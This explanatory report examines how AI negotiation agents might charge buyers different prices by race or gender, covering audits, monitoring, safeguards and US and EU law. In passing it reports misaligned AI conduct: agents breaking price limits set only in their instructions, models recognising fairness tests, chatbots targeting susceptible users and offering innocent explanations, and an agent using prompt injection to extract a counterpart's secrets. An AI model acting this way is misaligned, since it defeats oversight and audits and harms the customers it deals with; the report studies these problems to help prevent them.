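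This version would detect an agent that dislikes a group, but it could miss one that discriminates for profit. An agent that only maximizes profit always takes the higher bid, so the price-equivalent of race would be zero. The same agent might still quote the Black buyer $1,000 more in a separate conversation, if it expected that buyer to pay.

A test with one buyer at a time would avoid this. The auditor could vary a single take-it-or-leave-it bid and find the amount that the agent accepts half the time from each group. If that amount is $21,000 for white men and $21,400 for Black men, the gap is $400. This test would still miss gaps in the prices the agent quotes before it receives a bid.

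Other difficulties would remain for any head-to-head test:

- **Order.** Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product about 97% of the time. If the auditor alternates the order, such a model appears to have no preference. The auditor has to look at the results for each position separately.
- **Indifference to price.** Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more. A large price-equivalent can mean that a model cares little about money, so the auditor also needs pairs that differ only in price.
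- **Precision.** Buecheler and colleagues treat 3% as the smallest effect their method can usefully measure. On a $20,000 car that is $600, more than the gap for Black women in Chicago.

### What names and scripts leave out

Names suggest social class as well as race. When Morla and colleagues asked models what they inferred from the names in their test, the models recognised the intended race almost perfectly, and their impressions of class followed it closely. A name audit therefore measures the combined effect of everything a name suggests. An auditor can help separate race from class by giving all buyers the same job and neighbourhood, as the Chicago researchers did, or by choosing names from each race that suggest different classes. If the gap disappears, the agent was probably responding to class, though some customers would still have paid more because of their names.

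A fixed script has a different weakness, since real customers don't all bargain alike. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had language models play buyers and sellers, each with one of six emotional states, and negotiate the prices of 350 products. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations and happy buyers in 28.91%, though happy buyers got worse prices than fearful ones. If an agent is quicker to read anger into one group's messages, an audit with only calm, polite buyers won't find the problem. Using several scripts, including a blunt one and a hesitant one, would make the test more realistic while keeping it controlled.

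Language models can simulate more varied buyers, but they have their own biases. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones who asked a GPT-4o agent to change or return orders. The agent completed 50.6% of the tasks for white speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. Estimates of the agent's success rate based on simulated customers were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Using a different model to play the customer also changed the agent's success rate by up to nine points.

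Simulated buyers may be least accurate for the group an audit is meant to protect. An auditor who uses them shouldn't tell the buyer's model which group it represents. The model can write its messages without a name, and a program can add the name before the seller sees them. The model then can't act out a stereotype, though it may still respond to how the seller treats it. A smaller test with real people would show whether the simulated results are plausible.

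### Testing the agent that customers will meet

A language model may behave differently once a firm builds it into a product. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added realistic details to hiring tests, such as a company's name, its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These details produced racial and gender differences of up to 12% in interview rates. An auditor should therefore test a negotiation agent through the chat window customers use, with its real instructions, price limits and customer database.

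Human supervision can also change how an agent bargains. Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult. Agents with a user won 13.7% more for their side on average, and about 36% more in a simple game with one buyer and one seller. If a sales manager can advise the agent in practice, a test without a manager doesn't measure how the agent bargains under those conditions.

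Small changes in wording may also affect the results, although the evidence is mixed. When Buecheler and colleagues reworded their question, some of the price-equivalents they measured shifted by up to eight percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two other versions of their instructions and found no effect on the racial gap. Running the audit with several versions of the agent's instructions takes little extra work and can show whether wording matters for that agent.

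An agent might also recognise the test and behave better. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models a request they had received earlier and asked what it was for. When the request contained four applications that were identical except for the names, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They had also ranked all four applicants equally in every such case. This doesn't prove they were hiding a preference, because they also gave equal ranks to applicants who differed only in a hobby.

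Disguising the test helps keep models from recognizing it. Models identified as tests only 2% of the requests in which the applications varied in quality, and none of those with a single application. But the question used to check whether models recognize the test must not suggest the answer. When the researchers offered "a test of fairness" as one of several choices, models picked it for 74% of the requests in which every applicant came from the same group. The disguise can also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran report that gaps in *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models distribute charitable aid, grew several times larger when the test was disguised.

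In a paired audit of a negotiation agent, each conversation contains only one buyer, so the agent never sees the two halves of a pair together. The head-to-head version of the price-equivalent test would lose this advantage.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

Most negotiation benchmarks can't reveal a price gap because the counterpart has no race or gender. Zhang and colleagues give the counterpart a reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Pan and colleagues use seven games, including the sale of a car and a bicycle, and describe users by their preferences and limits. Luca and colleagues vary emotion. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately kept their customers abstract.

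Benchmarks that vary race and gender usually don't involve bargaining. In *AgentFairBench*, a model makes a single decision about a job applicant, borrower or patient. The decision most like setting a price is choosing one of five interest-rate levels for a loan.

Combining the two kinds wouldn't be difficult. The counterpart that Zhang and colleagues built already follows fixed rules, so an auditor could add names to it without changing how it bargains. The auditor would have to assign the names independently of the reservation prices. Otherwise, an agent could charge one group more only because its members had higher reservation prices and bargained accordingly.

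### Monitoring real sales

Monitoring uses records of what the agent charged actual customers. These records reflect how people bargain, so monitoring can find disadvantages that a paired audit misses by design, such as a discount that goes only to customers who mention a rival's price. But it can't easily show why two groups paid different amounts, because the customers also differed in what they said, what they bought and how long they were willing to wait.

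It needs more data as well. In Chicago, the dealers' profits on final offers to white men had a standard deviation of $708. If real sales varied as much, detecting a $50 difference between two groups of equal size would take about 3,100 sales in each:

sales per group = 2 × (2.8 × 708 ÷ 50)²

A dealership that sells 100 cars a month would need more than five years to collect enough data. A company that supplies the same agent to hundreds of dealerships could have enough within weeks if the dealerships shared their data.

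Firms often don't know their customers' race, so they would have to ask or infer it from names and addresses. Misclassifying customers makes the price gap look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each inferred group belong to the other one, a true gap of $400 will look like $240. The records must also include people who left without buying, or the firm won't notice if the agent drives some customers away.

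Monitoring's main strength is that it continues after the audit ends. Facchini tested how models from several providers chose startups to invest in, then returned a year later. Of the four models in the original test, two had been retired and a third was no longer available in the same way. The fourth had the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed, and its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen to about four-fifths of its original size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. Facchini recommends recording the exact model version behind every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. New instructions, new price limits or further training on sales would be equally good reasons to repeat the audit of a negotiation agent.

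Auditors can also use saved conversations to make tests more realistic. Morla and colleagues define a disparity as the change in a model's action when an auditor repeats the same situation with a different demographic cue. An auditor could take a real negotiation, change only the customer's name and ask the agent for its next offer. This preserves how the customer actually bargained, which a script would not. But the auditor can replay only one step at a time, because the customer's next message was a reply to the original offer.

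## What would prevent such gaps, and at what cost?

No single measure prevents every price gap, and the most dependable ones limit how much an agent can vary its price. A posted price prevents gaps in the price itself, but the seller gives up haggling. Hiding the customer's name lets the seller keep haggling, but it fails if the agent can use other information, such as an address, instead. A developer could also penalise gaps during training, though nobody appears to have tried this on a negotiation agent.

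### The case for different prices

Charging people different prices can help many of them. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, studied this at ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. They first quoted random prices to new customers. They then used the results to predict how each company would respond to a price, based on details it gave when it registered, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits it offered.

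The most profitable single price would have been $327 a month. Dubé and Misra estimate that personalized prices would earn 19% more profit than that price, and that 63% of customers would pay less than $327. Small companies with part-time staff were the most likely to pay less.

However, customers' average surplus, meaning the value they got beyond what they paid, fell by 25%, from about $95 to $71. An earlier version, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2021), reported a 23% fall. Customers as a whole lost more than the firm gained, and the losses fell on the minority who valued the service most, often larger companies that offered generous benefits.

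These customers were companies, and the model assumed they couldn't haggle or get the same service from a competitor. Who pays more also matters. At ZipRecruiter it was mostly the bigger companies, but the Chicago dealers quoted their highest prices to Black men. Personalized prices can benefit most customers while charging a disadvantaged minority more.

### Hiding who the customer is

A firm can remove names, photographs and addresses before a message reaches its agent, and add them back for delivery once the price is final. The agent then can't respond to those details, but it may still respond to others that correlate with race or gender.

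Suppose groups A and B from the earlier example are the same size, and the firm hides customers' names from its agent but lets it see which part of the city each customer lives in. The north side is home to 70% of group B and 20% of group A.

| | North side | Rest of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who belong to group B | 78% | 27% |
| Profit per customer at a $500 quote | $220 | $402 |
| Profit per customer at a $2,000 quote | $480 | $298 |
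| Most profitable quote | $2,000 | $500 |

The agent would quote group B an average of $1,550 and group A an average of $800, so hiding names would halve the original $1,500 price gap. A paired audit that gave both buyers the same address would find no price gap.

Hiding more information from an agent doesn't always close the gap. When researchers hid one trait at a time from shopping agents, only hiding the user's finances closed it, and hiding other traits sometimes widened it. Ahmed and colleagues warn that even grouping customers by product preferences can produce clusters that match protected groups. They recommend monitoring prices by group, which is hard for a firm that has deleted its customers' demographic data.

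A firm could go further and give the agent only the customer's bid and a standard code for each question. The agent would then see no dialect or tone, but it would have trouble answering a question that no code covers.

Hiding information can also make customers worse off. When the two groups are the same size, an agent that can't tell them apart quotes everyone $2,000. Dubé and Misra found milder cases when they simulated 62 combinations of the facts that ZipRecruiter could use to set prices. Which facts were hidden mattered more than how many. When ZipRecruiter could use only the benefits a company offered, customers kept almost $1 less surplus on average than when it could also use the type of company and the number of job openings. Other restrictions helped customers, such as barring ZipRecruiter from using the state a company was in.

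### Posted prices and narrow limits

If a dealer posts a price of $21,000 for a car and sticks to it, every buyer pays the same. If the dealer's agent may take up to $400 off, the gap between buyers can't exceed $400. A separate program should enforce the limit, because negotiation agents have broken limits that appeared only in their written instructions.

The cost to the seller is the profit it makes by haggling. In tests by Bergemann and colleagues, AI sellers did best when they opened high and came down gradually. A low ceiling on the opening price would leave little room for that. A dealership that makes half its profit from a tenth of its customers could lose the most.

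A looser ceiling can prevent much of the harm at a lower cost. ZipRecruiter refused to charge anyone more than $499, partly because it feared annoying customers. Dubé and Misra estimate that with this ceiling, personal prices still earned over 8% more than the best single price, and the loss of customer surplus shrank from 25% to 2%. However, customers had 11% less surplus than they would have had at $249, the single price that ZipRecruiter actually chose.

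A cap doesn't affect price differences below it, though. An agent that charges white men $300 and Black men $450 would comply with a $499 cap. The gap can also move into delivery fees, warranties, deposits or the interest on a loan, so a limit should cover everything the customer pays.

### Stating a figure

Stating an explicit figure has reduced gaps in three settings: repair shops' quotes to men and women, GPT-4's suggested offers for cars and houses, and shopping agents' flight recommendations to richer and poorer users. For flights, a $200 limit reduced the gap more than the word "cheapest" did.

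In the repair study, naming a market price may have closed the gender gap partly by raising men's quotes. Busse and colleagues found that women's quotes were about $23 higher than men's when callers said they had no idea of the price. When callers instead named $365, roughly the market price, women's quotes were about $13 lower and men's were about $10 higher, though the men's increase was of borderline significance. Callers of either sex who named $510 got quotes about $34 higher than those who named $365.

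Busse and colleagues conclude that the shops had used gender to guess what callers expected to pay, and stopped when callers told them. Giving the seller a figure helps when it replaces the guess that causes the gap. A car's market value doesn't show whether a customer will visit another dealer, so an agent that uses race to guess this could still do so after being given the value.

### Telling the agent not to discriminate

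The cheapest measure is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions, such as "Do not let a customer's race or gender affect the price." No published study appears to have tested this on an agent that bargains. Priyanshu and colleagues gave their shopping agents only neutral instructions, and they note that they didn't test explicit instructions against profiling.

Results from other tasks are discouraging. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, the 2025 hiring study, found that instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic company details. Identifying the patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to race and gender, and neutralising them, worked better. In the résumé study by Keita and colleagues, models playing the role of an expert with fairness training still suggested higher salaries for the male versions.

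An instruction not to discriminate can only work if the agent can detect when it applies. An agent that quotes higher prices to people who write in a certain dialect may not classify this as racial discrimination. If training also rewards the agent for higher prices, it will favour any behaviour that raises them, including ignoring the instruction.

The sentence is still worth testing, since running an audit with and without it would take little extra work. The audit should compare prices rather than ask the agent whether it discriminates, because the chatbots that learned to target susceptible users nearly always had an innocent explanation for what they did.

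### Penalising the gap during training

A developer can change what training rewards so that a price gap no longer pays. Instead of maximising profit alone, the agent would maximise

objective = expected profit per customer − λ × |price gap|

The vertical bars mean that a gap counts equally whichever group pays more. The penalty weight λ (lambda) is how much profit per customer the developer is willing to give up to shrink the gap by one dollar. When λ is zero, the agent is trained only for profit, as usual.

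The developer would measure the gap with a paired audit during training and include the average price difference in the objective. The next table shows the quotes that maximise this objective for groups A and B, assuming each customer gets one take-it-or-leave-it quote.

| λ | If A is 80% of customers | If A is 50% of customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 to A, $2,000 to B | $500 to A, $2,000 to B |
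| 0.05 | $500 to A, $2,000 to B | $500 to A, $2,000 to B |
| 0.08 | $500 to everyone | $500 to A, $2,000 to B |
| 0.12 | $500 to everyone | $2,000 to everyone |

When A makes up 80% of customers, the $1,500 gap raises profit by $84 per customer, or 5.6 cents for each dollar of gap, so the agent drops the gap once the weight λ exceeds 0.056. When the groups are the same size, the gap raises profit by $150 per customer, so λ has to exceed 0.10. A weight that removes the gap in one market can therefore leave it unchanged in another.

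The problem is worse in the last row of the table, where the agent closes the gap by charging A more. This costs the firm $150 per customer and does nothing for B. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) distinguishes between criteria based on equality between groups and "Rawlsian" ones, after the philosopher John Rawls, which are based on how the worst-off group fares. A developer could apply a Rawlsian criterion by penalising the higher of the two groups' prices instead of the difference between them. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the best policy would be to quote everyone $500. Profit would fall from $530 to $320 per customer, so in this deliberately extreme example, protecting B without hurting A would cost the firm about 40% of its profit.

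The developer also has to decide what should be equal. In *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (2024), a firm maximises profit multiplied by a fairness score, which falls when one group buys more often than another. A government uses taxes and subsidies to push firms toward the same kind of fairness. If this standard were applied strictly to groups A and B, it would create a new price gap, because the most profitable way to make both groups equally likely to buy is to quote A $500 and B $100.

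A strict limit on the price gap between groups is an alternative to a penalty, which lets an agent keep a gap that is profitable enough. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (Chen, 2021) describes a method for a seller that doesn't yet know how two groups will respond to prices. The seller learns while selling, but must always keep the difference between the groups' prices within the limit. These methods set one price for each group, so they would need adapting for an agent that haggles in words.

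Chance would complicate the training. If each update used 100 pairs and the paired differences had a standard deviation of $600, an agent with no real gap would still appear to have one, averaging about $48 in one direction or the other. A developer would need large samples to avoid penalising the agent for chance differences.

The penalty also covers only what the developer measures. An agent trained with pairs of names might still treat people differently based on dialect, or charge everyone the same price but end negotiations sooner with one group. The training pairs should therefore vary several cues, and the penalty should also cover failed deals and fees. A separate audit should use names and scripts that were not used in training.

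### Protecting the buyer

Buyers can guard against some of these gaps themselves by having their own agent negotiate. The agent can leave out the buyer's name, write in a neutral style, cite a market price, concede slowly and ask for a discount every time. In the repair study, shops agreed to lower the price 26% of the time when callers asked, and women's requests succeeded about ten percentage points more often than men's.

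A buyer's agent needs little more than the product and a price limit to bargain. If it also has access to its client's inbox, it may decide the client can afford more. It can also leak what it knows to the other side. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School covering more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. In one of them, an agent tried to get private information from its counterpart by "prompt injection", slipping instructions for the other model into a message.

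Sellers might also refuse to deal with such agents or charge their users more. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) asked Zach Shefska about this. Shefska is chief executive of CarEdge, which provides AI agents that negotiate with car dealers. Shefska argued that a dealer who gives a person a written price should need a good reason to withhold it from that person's agent. He expects dealers to welcome agents because they bring customers who are ready to buy. However, his company benefits if they do, and dealers who profit from uninformed customers may not welcome agents.

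This kind of protection helps only people who have a good agent. Everyone else still faces the same seller, which may then rely on them even more for its high markups. Prompts that tell disadvantaged buyers to beg also make them humiliate themselves for a price that others get without asking.

### Proving which rule set the price

A seller can promise that its agent ignores race and gender, but a buyer has no way to check. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) works out in theory what would happen if agents could prove such promises to each other. A dealer might publish a digital fingerprint of its pricing program and a list of the data the program may use. Each offer would come with a proof that the buyer's agent could check before accepting.

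One kind of proof can show what the firm authorised its agent to do, another which kinds of data the agent used or left out, and another that the published program produced the offer. A list price proves only that nobody will pay more than that amount. To show that a customer's name did not affect the offer, the dealer needs the proof about data.

One of Xie's numerical examples compares bargaining with and without verification. Without it, the seller charges whatever earns most, and the buyer's agent insists on keeping at least 25% of the estimated value. With it, the seller commits to a restrained price, and the buyer's agent accepts as little as 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of verification, mainly because the buyer's agent accepts higher prices when it insists on keeping less.

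Two agents can honestly follow the same rule and still fail to agree on a sale. Suppose the rule is that the buyer should pay 10% less than the car is worth to them. The seller's agent estimates this value at $24,000 and offers the car for $21,600. The buyer's agent estimates it at $23,000 and won't pay more than $20,700. A proof that the seller's agent followed the rule doesn't show which estimate is right.

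Verification can also help a seller charge more. If a dealer proves that its data point to a high value, the buyer's agent may accept a high price it would otherwise have refused. Sellers may therefore offer too much of this proof and too little of the kind that protects buyers, since the seller pays for the proof and the buyer gets part of the benefit.

Xie stresses that following a rule doesn't make the rule fair. A dealer could truthfully prove that its program never received a name while the program set prices by neighbourhood. The proof offers even less assurance if the program is a language model that reads the whole conversation, because the conversation may contain cues to the buyer's race or gender.

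### Duties to both sides

An agent could also owe a duty to the party it bargains with. A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in another person's interest, as a lawyer does for a client. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a neutral intermediary that keeps both sides' secrets. Pairs of people first negotiated the sale of a web domain. GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted.

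Waiting until the price is agreed gives people a reason to be honest. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is open, because the seller could use it to ask for more. Once the price is set, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. People who had the intermediary rated their satisfaction with the deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who negotiated without one, though some of the difference may come from the attention people received in an interview. But the intermediary left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and added terms such as payment dates and help with the transfer. A buyer who had agreed to pay too much because of race or gender would still pay too much, even though they might be more satisfied with the deal.

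An intermediary could step in earlier and propose the price without knowing who either person was. Both sides would have a reason to misstate what they would accept. Yang and Nyarko avoided this problem by waiting. They also describe a legal objection from Lina Khan and David Pozen, who argue that a company can't be fully loyal to its users when it also owes a duty to its shareholders. Andrew Tuch replies that the law already handles people who owe duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker for an intermediary that serves two people in one deal and makes no money from their information.

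Anthropic is considering what its agents owe the other side in a negotiation. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was asking law firms how lawyers handle this question. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes the problem as keeping a machine loyal to its client without overriding the other side's interests. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is working on "negotiation norms" for dealings between models. It is weighing how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of another agent. It has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment.

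The company has some evidence on the trade-off from September, when employees ranked the books they wanted and their agents then traded books. Agents told to be tough did slightly better for their users. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their own user's list so that everyone would get one.

None of the reported questions is about race or gender. General honesty rules wouldn't be enough, because an agent can quote a woman $500 more than a man without saying anything false. A useful rule would have to forbid agents from basing offers on a counterpart's race or gender, and someone would still have to audit the prices.

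### Matching the measure to the cause

An agent may quote one group higher prices because it copies stereotypes from human writing, because it guesses what a customer will pay, or because training rewarded it for charging that group more. Preventive measures don't work equally well against all three causes.

| Measure | Copying | Guessing | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide identity | Works if no other cue remains | Works until the agent finds a proxy | Weak, since training rewards the search for proxies |
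| Post a price or narrow the range | Limits the gap | Limits the gap | Limits the gap |
| State an accurate figure | Best evidence so far | Works if it replaces the guess | Little reason to expect an effect |
| Instruct the agent | May help | May help | Likely to fail |
| Penalise the gap in training | Works for the cues tested | Works for the cues tested | Removes the incentive if the weight is high enough |
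| Use a buyer's agent | Helps if it hides the cue | Helps if it gives little away | Helps only its own client |

The table omits proofs about pricing rules because they only make another measure believable. The same is true of a negotiation norm until a developer builds it into the agent.

A firm whose agent runs on instructions alone could start by hiding names, supplying a market value and narrowing the range of prices. These measures cost little, and the firm can audit the agent to see whether they were enough. A firm that trains its agent on profit also needs the limit on prices or the penalty, because each round of training can bring back a gap that the other measures had removed.

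## What does the law forbid, and could anyone prove a breach?

US federal law forbids sellers from charging someone more because of race, but the buyer has to prove that the seller did it on purpose. Federal law gives women less protection against higher prices, unless the purchase involves a loan. EU law covers both race and gender, and can forbid a pricing rule that harms one group even if the seller didn't intend it to. Under either system, a buyer who suspects an AI agent of discrimination would have trouble finding out what anyone else paid.

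### Race and the right to make a contract

Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1866 to give formerly enslaved people the same rights as other citizens. Part of it survives as section 1981 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Equal rights under the law*, which gives everyone the same right "to make and enforce contracts" as white citizens. The Congressional Research Service's *42 U.S.C. § 1981's Contract Clause* (2023) explains that the section applies to private businesses, and that courts have considered claims against banks, hotels and restaurants. White people and people of Arab ancestry can also bring claims under it.

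In 1991 Congress specified that the right includes the "terms, and conditions" of a contract. Price is one of those terms, so a dealer who sells to Black customers but charges them more can break the law.

The buyer must prove that the seller discriminated intentionally. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2020, the buyer must also show that the harm would not have happened if they were of another race. If a dealer quotes a Black buyer $21,700 but would have quoted $20,600 to a white buyer who said the same things, race caused the $1,100 difference. If the dealer would have quoted both $21,700, the claim fails, even if the dealer disliked Black customers.

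A seller can discriminate intentionally without disliking anyone. The statistical discrimination that the Chicago researchers suspected also treats Black customers worse because of race, and a seller can't defend it by showing that its guess about them is right on average. It would therefore be illegal, though a buyer would have to prove it.

Buyers can sue for compensation and sometimes for punitive damages. They have four years to bring claims that the 1991 change made possible.

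### Women have less protection

No general federal civil rights law forbids a dealer to quote a woman $500 more than a man for the same car. Section 1981 doesn't cover sex. Neither does the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bars discrimination in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, which also doesn't generally apply to car dealers.

Some states do forbid it. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act requires all businesses to treat customers equally regardless of sex, race and several other traits. In 1985 the state's supreme court applied it to car washes that gave women a discount. Customers who win a claim get at least $4,000, so suing can be worthwhile even over a price gap of a few hundred dollars. But they generally have to prove intent, as under section 1981.

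### When the dealer arranges a loan

Federal law protects women when they borrow. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally covered sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, age and other traits in 1976. The act forbids creditors to discriminate in "any aspect of a credit transaction", including the interest rate. A dealer who adds a larger markup to a woman's loan because of her sex can therefore break federal law, even though in some states the same dealer could legally charge her more for the car.

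For almost 50 years, federal rules also allowed claims of disparate impact against lenders. In April 2025, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing rules against disparate impact, according to the National Law Review. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, then removed disparate impact from its credit rules in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective July 21, 2026.

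The CFPB argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a trait and does not mention effects, unlike the federal laws on jobs and housing. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Civil rights and community development groups sued in October to overturn the rule, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

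The new rule still forbids lenders from deliberately using a neutral-looking feature, such as an address, as a proxy for race. An agent that finds a proxy like this during training may escape that ban, because nobody chose the proxy to disadvantage anyone.

The CFPB's new rule applies to the finance company behind a loan, but it doesn't directly change the rules for most car dealers, who set the markup, because the Federal Reserve writes their credit rules. A borrower can still argue in court that the Act itself covers disparate impact, since neither the president nor the CFPB has the final word on what a law means. The new rule doesn't affect section 1981 claims about the price of the car, which already required proof of intent.

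### Rules on prices based on personal data

Some states and cities now regulate prices based on a customer's personal data, whatever the customer's race or gender. Since November 10, 2025, New York has required businesses that set such prices by algorithm to display a notice. According to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*, the notice reads "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state's attorney general enforces the law and doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. Penalties can reach $1,000 per violation, according to Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*.

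Data Protection Report's *New York's algorithmic pricing law* (2025) explains that personal data means anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device. A name typed into a chat fits that definition, so a dealer whose agent uses names to set prices may have to display the notice. But the law doesn't forbid prices based on personal data, and the notice wouldn't show customers which data affected the price or whether Black customers pay more.

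Other measures go further. New Jersey banned surveillance pricing in July 2026, though the ban appears to be for groceries (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026). New York's legislature sent the governor a ban covering certain products in June (Law360, *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*). New York's City Council approved a broader ban in November (*NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). In California, a lawmaker was still trying to pass restrictions in August (CBS News, *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*).

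A ban of this kind is easier to enforce than discrimination law in one respect, because the regulator has to show only that personal data changed a price, not that one race or gender paid more. Haggling complicates this, because customers reveal information as they talk. If a buyer says her old car broke down yesterday and the agent stops offering discounts, it isn't obvious whether the agent has used personal data or simply bargained.

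### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

The EU adopted a directive on racial equality in 2000 and one on gender equality in goods and services in 2004. Both apply to sellers that serve the public, so they cover a car dealer's prices as well as its loans. Member states must write these rules into national law and can make them stricter.

*Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* explains the two kinds of discrimination that the directives forbid. Direct discrimination is close to disparate treatment in US law, and sellers can almost never justify it. Even accurate statistics might not excuse it. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on risk.

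Indirect discrimination, the EU's version of disparate impact, occurs when a neutral practice puts one group at a "particular disadvantage". The seller's intentions don't matter, but the seller can defend the practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim.

A Bulgarian case from 2015 shows how this can apply to neighbourhoods. An electricity company installed meters six metres above the ground in districts where many Roma lived, and at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said the height prevented tampering. A resident named Nikolova complained that she couldn't read her meter. The Court of Justice held that the racial equality directive could protect her even though she wasn't Roma, and left the Bulgarian courts to decide whether the company had discriminated.

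Prices can follow the same pattern. The US tutoring company Princeton Review charged different prices in different areas. In 2015 the journalists Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Julia Angwin reported that areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as other areas to get higher prices. The company was presumably trying to increase profit, not to charge Asian customers more.

Under section 1981, an Asian customer would have to prove that the company raised prices in certain areas because of who lived there. In the EU, the pattern of higher prices could itself support a claim of indirect discrimination, and non-Asian customers in the same areas might also be able to sue. The company would then have to justify its prices.

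It is uncertain whether profit would justify discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to run a business, and the Court of Justice has accepted a company's wish to appear neutral to customers as a legitimate aim. But the aims it has accepted, such as preventing fraud, are usually more specific than profit. The court has also refused to let governments justify discrimination by the need to save money.

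Even if profit counts as a legitimate aim, the seller must show that it couldn't achieve that aim with less harm. This is harder to show if competitors charge everyone the same price. A court could also consider how large the price difference is, whether people need the product and how much market power the seller has. By those standards, a markup of €1,000 on a family's only car would be harder to defend than one of €2 on a book.

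Since May 2022, EU consumer law has also required online sellers to tell consumers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. As in New York, the notice doesn't show what other customers pay.

### A dealer's agent that reacts to names

Suppose a dealer tells its agent only to maximise profit, and the agent learns to quote $500 more to buyers with Black-sounding names. Nobody at the dealership mentioned race or noticed the pattern.

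The dealer is the most obvious party to sue, because the dealer is the seller and the agent is only software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That case concerned wrong information about fares and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but they would probably reject the same argument from a dealer.

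The developer's liability is less clear, since it doesn't sell the car. US courts may still hold some developers responsible. In 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which makes hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used the software. That claim arose under employment law, and nobody knows whether courts would apply the theory to the developer of a pricing agent.

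Intent is the hardest part of a US claim. The buyer could argue that the agent acts for the dealer and charges more because of the buyer's name, which would be intentional discrimination if a salesperson did it. The dealer could reply that no person made that choice. US courts also distinguish between adopting a policy because it harms a group and adopting it in spite of that harm, and a dealer who wanted only profit would claim the second. No court appears to have settled this for an AI agent that bargains.

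The table applies both systems to four versions of the agent.

| What the agent does | Section 1981 | EU racial equality directive |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction to charge Black buyers more | Illegal | Direct discrimination |
| Learns to charge more when it sees a Black-sounding name | Race may be the cause, but the dealer can dispute intent | Direct if the court treats the name as a stand-in for ethnic origin, otherwise indirect unless justified |
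| Learns to charge more in areas where many Black people live | Probably legal unless someone chose the areas because of race | Indirect unless justified |
| Gives a discount to anyone who mentions a rival's quote | Legal | Indirect if it puts Black buyers at a particular disadvantage, but easier to justify |

A dealer who learned of the $500 difference and left the agent running would find it harder to call the discrimination accidental, which gives dealers a reason not to check for such differences. US credit law reduces this problem for loans by letting lenders keep the results of certain voluntary tests out of court, provided they correct any violations they find. Section 1981 has no similar rule for prices.

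### Which records would show it?

Software can make the cause of a high quote easier to prove than it was in Chicago, because an expert with access to the dealer's agent can replay a real buyer's conversation under different names. If the average quote rose by $500 with Black-sounding names, the name almost certainly caused the increase. The dealer could still argue that the agent was responding to the social class the name suggested.

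Replaying a negotiation requires the exact version of the model, its instructions and price limits, the customer data it could see, and the full conversation. If the developer has retired that model, the test may no longer be possible. To show a wider pattern, a buyer would also need the quotes given to other customers, including those who left without buying. The most useful records for showing intent would be the reward used in training, any audit results, and what managers wrote when they saw those results.

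The buyer will seldom have any of this before suing. US courts dismiss a complaint unless it contains facts that make discrimination plausible, and the buyer usually can't demand the dealer's records until the complaint has passed that test. A buyer who knows only her own price has little to put in the complaint.

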